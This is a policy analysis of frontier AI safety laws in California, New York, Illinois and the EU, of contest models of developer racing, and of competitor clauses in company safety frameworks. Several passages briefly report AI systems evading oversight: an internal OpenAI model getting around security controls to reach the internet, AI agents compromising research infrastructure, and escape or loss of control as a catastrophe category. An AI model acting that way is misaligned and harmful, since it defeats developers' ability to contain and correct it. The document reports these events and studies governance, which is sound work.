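California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. Each covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address catastrophes, which they define as single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped human control.

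Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer chooses its approach to each subject, and the law doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

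New York amended its RAISE Act after passing it, to follow California's law more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives a new state office the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, but requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they register and pay a share of the office's costs. Registration is open, and the state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

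The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) added an annual audit. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and kept its commitments, and whether its senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The audit does not assess whether the developer's models are safe. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

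The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European AI Office designate smaller models that pose comparable risks. Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and its safety chapter also covers dangers to society such as large-scale manipulation. Developers that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. According to CSIS, companies and prominent researchers fought over even this reduced requirement.

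| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Optional | Optional | Annual audit | Evaluation of models, with exceptions |
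| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's spending for the hypothetical developer with a $10 billion research budget. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A European fine could reach €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover, which is enough to affect a decision about testing.

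### Who escapes

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves out capable models trained with less computing power. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The number above the threshold is probably higher, since developers often keep their training figures secret. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's inexpensive R1, but the final version doesn't. The European AI Office could designate such a model directly.

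The revenue test would also leave out a new company that raised billions from investors and trained a model above the threshold but had no sales. It would still have to publish a basic report with each model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties for neglecting those duties apply only to large developers.

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. They define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so releasing the weights triggers the duty to report. However, a company that gives its models away may stay below the $500 million revenue threshold, unless it belongs to a large group, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. The EU's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those in its highest risk category.

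Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer, American or foreign, whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes every major frontier developer. But a state would find it much harder to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. If that company has released its model weights, Americans can also keep using copies after it leaves the market.

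Some gaps in SB 53 matter more for a race between developers than for ordinary use. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, so it can use its best model to speed up its own research without publishing one. The theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

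### Four kinds of cost

Legal duties fall into four groups by their effect on a developer. A duty may add no cost, because the developer already does what the law requires. It may add a fixed cost, which is the same whether the developer releases one model a year or ten. It may add a cost that grows with capability or pace, or it may delay a release.

| Duty | Cost to a typical large developer |
|---|---|
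| Publishing a framework | None, or a small fixed cost |
| Publishing a report with each model | None, or a small cost per model |
| Registering and paying a share of the regulator's costs | Fixed |
| Running an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | Fixed |
| Annual audit | Mostly fixed |
| Assessing the risks of each new model | Grows with pace |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Grows with capability and pace, and may cause some delay |

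The state laws contain good evidence that publication costs large developers little. California's legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported enough. California's law also lets a developer comply by putting the required information in its system card, the document that many developers already publish about a new model's tests and limits. A developer with a vague framework or no system card would have to do more, so the floor could add to its costs but not to those of rivals whose existing practice already meets it.

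Complying with several state laws doesn't multiply a developer's costs, because the same documents can satisfy all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. The states also accept equivalent federal incident reporting if their regulators approve it. Europe adds some paperwork. Under the AI Act, similar disclosures go to regulators instead of the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

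Assessing a model is different because the developer has to repeat it for each new model. Under the state laws, the amount of work depends on what the developer put in its own framework. The EU code is stricter, and its exception for similar models makes a small improvement cheaper to release than a large one. If outside evaluators examine only models that differ substantially from earlier ones, the cost falls mainly on large gains in capability.

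No state law imposes a waiting period or requires government approval before release, unlike the pacing law that Anthropic's chief has proposed. A developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model, so it may have to delay the release if its assessments run late. It can avoid that delay by testing while it finishes the model.

### A contest for a prize

A simple contest shows why the kind of cost matters. Suppose *n* equal developers compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of what they all spend. (Economists call this a Tullock contest.) If every rival spends *y*, a developer that spends *x* expects to gain

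*Vx* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*) − *x*

It keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the prize it can expect. Since the developers are equal, *x* and *y* are the same at that point, and each spends

*V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

| Developers | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1875*V* | 0.75*V* | 0.0625*V* |
| 3 | 0.222*V* | 0.667*V* | 0.111*V* |
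| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* | 0.25*V* |

A fixed cost reduces each developer's profit but doesn't change what it gains by spending another dollar on speed, so spending stays the same unless a developer leaves. With a prize of $100 billion, each of four developers expects a profit of $6.25 billion, so a fixed cost below that doesn't drive any of them out. The cost would have to exceed $11.1 billion to leave only two. Registration fees and audits cost far less than that.

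If two of the four developers did leave, each of the other two would spend a third more, but total spending would fall by a third. Whether that counts as a more intense race depends on how progress happens. AI advances faster if the best-funded developer sets the pace, but it may advance more slowly if developers learn a lot from each other's work. Gan's model, which includes the risk of a catastrophe, points to slower progress when there are fewer developers.

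A cost that grows with a developer's pace has a different effect. Suppose a duty doubles the cost of each unit of speed for everyone. Each developer spends as much as before but moves half as fast. Profits don't change, because nobody has fallen behind. Developers in this contest would have no financial reason to oppose the duty, provided it covered all their rivals.

Real duties add far less than that. If a new model costs $1 billion to develop and assessing it costs another $20 million, speed becomes 2 percent more expensive and each developer moves about 2 percent more slowly.

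A delay that applies equally to every developer postpones the prize without changing anyone's chance of winning it. For a developer that discounts future income by 10 percent a year, a two-month delay makes the prize worth about 1.6 percent less, so its spending falls by the same percentage. The public gets the model two months later, but the developer can spend those months working on the next one.

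In the contest, a cheap floor could also speed up the race without changing how developers differ in safety. If a law made hospitals and banks more willing to buy AI and raised the prize by 10 percent, every developer would spend 10 percent more. There is little reason to expect a published framework to have this effect, because few customers seem to choose a developer for its safety. An audit that buyers trusted might have more effect.

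### Raising rivals' costs

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with these laws took $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a developer that had just passed the $500 million threshold, but only 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion. A large company may therefore support a rule because it hurts competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

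Developers that are already behind are the easiest to drive out. Suppose three developers in a contest are equal and a fourth pays 30 percent more for each unit of speed. With a prize of $100 billion, the fourth has a 9 percent chance of winning and expects a profit of about $0.9 billion, while each leader expects $9.1 billion. A fixed cost of $1 billion per developer would exceed the fourth's expected profit and make it leave. Each leader's expected profit would then rise to $10.1 billion, after subtracting the new cost. Each leader would also spend about 5 percent more on speed, though total speed would fall by about 4 percent.

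A duty that raises the cost of speed for only some developers can make the industry more concentrated without making the leader go faster. If two developers are equal and the cost doubles for one, the other's profit rises from 0.25*V* to 0.44*V*. But the favoured developer slows down by 11 percent, because its weakened rival puts less pressure on it.

The same arithmetic applies when a foreign rival is exempt from the rules. If the floor doubled an American developer's cost of speed, the rival's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 67 percent. If the floor raised that cost by only 2 percent, the rival's chance would rise to 50.5 percent. The complaint that rules help China is therefore much stronger against a demanding floor than against the floors now in force.

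Some evidence suggests that large developers can readily accept these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois bill (Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* reports that, before the bill passed, legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. The companies' approval could reflect an attempt to burden smaller rivals, a sincere wish for regulation, or a preference for a mild law over a harsher one.

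The exemption for smaller developers counts against the suspicion, since a company hoping to burden startups gains little from a law that exempts most of them. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, accepts that any compliance burden hurts startups more than established companies. But he argues that few startups spend $100 million on training, the threshold in the version of the RAISE Act he defended, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The revenue threshold in the final version exempts some of these startups too.

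Actual compliance costs would be better evidence than anyone's motives, but there is little to measure yet because SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the other two state laws haven't taken effect. For now, the provisions on system cards and shared documents suggest low costs, and the Illinois audit is the main exception. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a significant new obligation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If qualified auditors are still scarce by then, the largest developers may hire them first, and smaller developers could pay more or struggle to comply.

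A regulator can ask each developer what it spent on lawyers, registration and audits, and separately what it spent on assessing its latest model, without waiting for academic studies. It can then compare the first figure with the smallest covered developer's profit to see whether any developer is likely to leave, and the second with the cost of developing the model to see how much the floor slows each step.

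### Which duties could shift competition

Most of the current duties can't plausibly change how hard developers compete on capability. Registration, incident reports and whistleblower channels cost too little to drive anyone out, and most large developers were already publishing frameworks. Assessing each new model could slow developers slightly, especially under the EU code. The Illinois audit might discourage a developer close to the revenue threshold, though a company with $500 million in sales seems unlikely to stop building frontier models because of it.

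These laws also do little to make developers look alike. Developers can still promise more than their rivals, and Illinois requires them to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form, which should make comparison easier. In the four-link argument, this lowers the chance that the floor narrows differences in safety, perhaps from 70 to 40 percent. But the laws also hardly slow anyone, so the probability of the fourth link rises from 70 to about 90 percent. The other two links are that safety had won business, at 20 percent, and that freed effort goes into capability, at 30 percent. Multiplying all four gives about 2 percent.

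The duty most likely to produce the feared effect is a developer's duty to follow its own framework. All three states can penalise a large developer for breaking it, and from 2028 Illinois auditors will look for breaches. Each test a developer promises is another promise it can break, so the most careful developer has a new reason to promise less. The fines are small, but a public finding that it broke its word could be embarrassing. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three state laws limits what counts as a justification, so a developer could cite a rival's latest release.

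## Reading company safety frameworks for clauses about competitors

Before the state laws took effect, several developers had included clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax their safeguards in response to a rival's release. These clauses are the best documentary evidence of how a company plans to respond when a rival takes more risk.

### How a framework works

A framework takes each new model through four steps. OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in 2026 is a recent example.

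1. **The developer defines a capability threshold.** OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
2. **It evaluates the model.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
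3. **It applies the safeguards that the threshold requires.** These can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
4. **It decides whether to release the model.** If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer is supposed to wait.

Frameworks tend to be vaguest about the last step, pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing, and that it is unclear who can veto a decision.

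A rival's model can affect any of the four steps. A developer can base its threshold on what rivals' models already make possible, use a rival's model as the comparison in its tests, lower the safeguards it requires in response to a rival's model, or promise to wait only if rivals also wait. Someone who searches a framework for the word "competitor" will miss some of these clauses.

### What five developers have written

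Many of the clauses depend on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2 percent a year with the models already on sale, and a new model would raise it to 2.1 percent. The absolute risk would then be 2.1 percent, and the new model's marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and developers can measure it against several baselines, such as the models of 2023 or their own previous model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) object specifically to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

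| Developer and date of text | Can it relax safeguards if a rival is riskier? | How does it judge risk? | Does a duty to pause depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It can cite rivals' risk to justify going ahead | Absolute, but it may also argue from marginal risk | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, on several conditions | Marginal when it uses its competitor clause | Indirectly, through the safeguards it requires |
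| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, for security | Partly marginal | No explicit link |
| Meta, February 2025 | In effect, yes | Marginal | Indirectly, through its threshold |
| xAI, 2025 | No known clause | Mostly by fixed test scores | No known clause |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

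That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it allows OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than whichever developer is. In FAR.AI's tests, a reusable jailbreak cost $58 for xAI's model and at least $14,000 for OpenAI's. If xAI's model had crossed the relevant threshold, OpenAI could meet this condition with a model that cost slightly more than $58 to jailbreak, though it probably wouldn't meet the condition about overall risk.

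Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns the security of model weights. The company may lower its recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company went further and warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence from the third version, announced that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). In the new version, the company still describes some safeguards as having limited value to society unless the whole field applies them.

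Meta builds the comparison with other models into its threshold. A Meta model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models could both fall short of the critical level, since an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

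xAI is not among the six companies that Williams and colleagues found comparing themselves with competitors. (Microsoft and Amazon are the other two.) Its framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR observes, and a limit on a model's own test score doesn't change when a rival releases something worse. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 71 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, compared with 30 percent for Meta, 20 percent for OpenAI, 8 percent for Anthropic and 3 percent for Google DeepMind. But a precise limit can still be a lenient one, and xAI received an F in the institute's overall index a year later.

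Competitor clauses spread quickly. Anthropic introduced a broad one in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have arrived at the idea separately. But if developers copy each other's safety practices, as the race-to-the-top argument holds, they can also copy the exceptions to those practices.

The frameworks also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. A regulator should ask each company for its latest version before relying on a comparison like the one above.

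### Why developers may misjudge their rivals

To use a competitor clause honestly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with each.

Developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. In 2026, it was also unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, which requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed this threshold by 15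 July. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the disagreement). A competitor without these researchers' access to confidential data would have to rely on published tests, which may exaggerate what a model can do.

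The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret for security reasons, and an outsider can't infer them all from how a model behaves. Two developers may also use different methods that work equally well. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's. Both mistakes make it easier for the company to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

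Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards can add to the total risk. A second model with weak safeguards could help a terrorist who can already get help from one model, because the terrorist might not know about the first, might find it hard to use, or might get further by combining the two. The risk of accidents depends on how many people use unsafe models. If a model gives dangerous health advice to one user in a million, a second such model with 100 million additional users would give it to about 100 more people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping. Adding a second such model roughly doubles the risk, even without counting the possibility that the two might help each other.

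The argument for competitor clauses is strongest for misuse when a dangerous model is already well known and easy to obtain, and weakest for loss of control, because another company's carelessness is no reason for a developer to think its own is harmless.

### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

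Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the paused developer can do less safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

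The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes regular reports on its models' risks, in which it must assess absolute risk and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its models add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. If this marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

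Defenders of the change say the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Version 2.2 also had a competitor clause. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers public goals.

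Critics reply that Anthropic has abandoned a promise people relied on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust and examines how far the company broke its word. The criticism has force because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic gives fast-moving rivals as its reason for dropping the promise. Any other developer could make the same argument. If each one believes that its rivals are less careful and that its own safety research is valuable, none will pause.

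The most important difference between the two versions is what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under version 2.2, it had to keep its safeguards unless a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.4 contains two commitments to delay, and both require evidence about rivals before they apply:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
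- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards when the evidence was unclear, while the new policy does not require it to delay. The evidence will usually be unclear, since developers usually know little about each other's models and safeguards.

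These commitments became more relevant on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research, based on the models it expected to build. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". Even so, neither commitment seems likely to apply soon. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote, so clear evidence of a lasting lead is hard to find. The second commitment would need strong safety arguments from every close competitor, and most companies in the Future of Life Institute's index failed on existential safety.

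A framework is a better guide to what a developer has promised than to everything it will do. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can pause even when its policy doesn't require it to, and in November it postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

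### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry. One careless developer could lead several others to relax their standards at once. Or each developer could accept a small increase in risk that seems reasonable on its own, and these could add up to a large increase that no one chose.

A made-up example shows how quickly the second process works. Three developers, A, B and C, take turns releasing models. At first, each accepts a 1 percent chance a year that its model will contribute to a catastrophe. Each then follows the same rule, which is that a new model may be 10 percent riskier than the last one released by anyone. After one round, the accepted risk is

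1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331 percent

It is a third higher than before, although no developer has accepted more than a 10 percent increase over the previous release. The table continues the example and adds two possible remedies.

| Release | Developer | Compared with the last release | Compared with the original 1% | Last release, with a legal limit of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.10% | 1.10% | 1.10% |
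| 2 | B | 1.21% | 1.10% | 1.21% |
| 3 | C | 1.33% | 1.10% | 1.33% |
| 4 | A | 1.46% | 1.10% | 1.46% |
| 5 | B | 1.61% | 1.10% | 1.50% |
| 6 | C | 1.77% | 1.10% | 1.50% |
| 9 | C | 2.36% | 1.10% | 1.50% |

The risk more than doubles in three rounds if each developer compares its model with the last release. If each compares it with the original level, the risk never rises above 1.1 percent. The permitted increase is 10 percent in both columns, so the moving baseline causes the whole difference.

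Developers can choose a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 can't change the comparison.

Real developers can't measure the risk of a catastrophe to within 10 percent, and they might not all use the full allowance. But uncertainty could make the gradual rise in risk harder to notice. If estimates are only accurate to within a factor of two, nobody could confirm that the risk had risen by a third.

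### Where a legal floor stops the slide

A legal limit of 1.5 percent would stop the rise in risk at the fifth release because the limit doesn't depend on what other developers have done. B could still point out that A's model has a risk of 1.46 percent, but that wouldn't exempt B from the limit.

Before that point, a model with a risk of 1.1 percent and one with a risk of 1.4 percent are equally legal, so the law gives a developer no reason to prefer the first. All three developers could raise their risk by half, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, without breaking the law. With a limit of 3 percent, the law would not affect any of them until the twelfth release.

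A floor can also prevent a sudden drop in safety standards. Suppose A and B accept a risk of 1 percent and C accepts 3 percent. If A and B have clauses like OpenAI's and can meet the other conditions, they could let their risk rise to just under 3 percent. A limit of 1.5 percent would force C to halve its risk and leave A and B much less room to raise theirs.

A floor that only copies current practice requires no changes when it takes effect, but it could later stop developers from weakening their safeguards. Anthropic's change in February shows that a voluntary commitment can disappear within a few years.

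The frameworks also offer some evidence on how a safety leader would react when a floor forces its rivals to improve. Under the competitor clauses, a developer may relax when a rival is less safe and has less excuse to do so when the rival improves, which makes their safety levels complements. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that reduces risk much more than its own at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The four-link argument depends on the leader relaxing because its rivals have become safer, and none of the known clauses lets a developer do that. A company could still do so without a clause, so this only slightly weakens the argument, which already had an estimated probability of about 2 percent.

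A floor could even trigger Anthropic's second commitment. If the law required every developer of highly capable models to argue strongly and publicly that those models are safe, Anthropic would have the evidence about its rivals that the commitment requires. Evaluators working inside the companies could also supply some of that evidence.

Current laws don't provide a fixed limit like the one in the example. The three state laws hold a large developer to its own framework, so a developer whose framework has a competitor clause can relax its safeguards and still comply. Williams and colleagues conclude that Europe's Code of Practice seems to let developers compare their security with that of open models, but leaves unclear whether they may judge other safety risks against competitors. If they may, the legal standard could weaken as competitors weaken their safeguards. A legislature can avoid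 this by naming a fixed baseline or by setting a minimum that outsiders can test, such as how much it must cost to find a reusable jailbreak.

A regulator also needs to know which document the law applies to. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. Regulators may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. Even a strict legal document may offer little protection if it allows exceptions based on what competitors do.

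## Checking the prediction against developers' behaviour since 2025

If floors intensify capability competition, developers should have changed their behaviour once the first floors applied, perhaps by releasing models sooner, testing them for less time or moving money from safety to capability. The European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's SB 53 in January 2026.

### Releases and delays

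The table lists some of the main releases around those dates, followed by the longest publicly known safety delays. Each release interval is the time since the previous model in the same line was released.

| Date | Event | Interval or delay |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | **EU duties begin to apply** | |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | |
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | 97 days |
| 17 November | xAI releases Grok 4.1 | 131 days |
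| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 238 days |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 days |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 29 days |
| January 2026 | **SB 53 begins to apply** | |
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 days |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 days |
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and the US government restricts it three days later | 18 days off the market |
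| 20 July | OpenAI restricts its training systems after a security incident | Two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August to 1 September | OpenAI works out whether Astra has crossed its "Critical" threshold | 25 days |
| By 30 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Less than a year after GPT-5.2 |
| November | Anthropic postpones the initial training of its next models | At least six weeks |

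Developers were already releasing models quickly before SB 53 applied. *The November Revolution* counts four organisations that advanced the frontier within 24 days, starting on 17 November 2025. California's governor had signed the law that September, so developers knew it was coming, but its light duties gave them little reason to rush out models before it applied.

After January, Anthropic's interval between releases fell from 111 days to 73, while OpenAI's rose from 29 to 56. These intervals depend on what counts as a release. If GPT-5.1 isn't counted, OpenAI went 126 days between models in 2025 and seems to have sped up sharply in 2026. A developer can also shorten its intervals by splitting the same improvement into several small releases.

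### Testing time and spending

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model, so nobody outside the companies can directly check whether testing became shorter. No leading developer appears to publish how it divides its budget between capability and safety either. The long delays all came after SB 53 took effect, but the law doesn't seem to have caused any of them. The federal government took Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI paused training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

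OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives unusually detailed figures on how a safety restriction affected other work. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, fell by 59.2 percent. Other models used 17.2 percent more, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by about 2 percent.

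So a rule that holds back one model may hardly reduce a developer's overall capability research. This makes it more plausible that the gain for capability outweighs any slowdown, which is the last of the four links. But OpenAI imposed this restriction on itself, and the computing power moved from one set of models to another. None of it came from safety work that a floor had made unnecessary.

The best public figure on safety effort is evidence against the prediction. OpenAI estimates that the workweeks its researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this was the largest absolute rise in any area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the July incident. Capability work may have grown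 more across several areas combined, so safety's share could still have fallen.

### The sevenfold acceleration

The most striking sign of a speed-up after SB 53 comes from OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

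*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in November, even though they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In a year, a model with a perplexity of 2 would improve to about 1.96 at the earlier rate and 1.71 at the later one.

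The break came only a month after SB 53 began to apply, too soon for the law to have caused it directly, although the timing fits the claim that floors intensify competition. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a model released in February would have started training by about October 2025. The EU duties came early enough to have influenced such a model, but only if OpenAI changed its research plans almost immediately.

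Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly by other means, so the slow fall in loss doesn't mean competition was weak.

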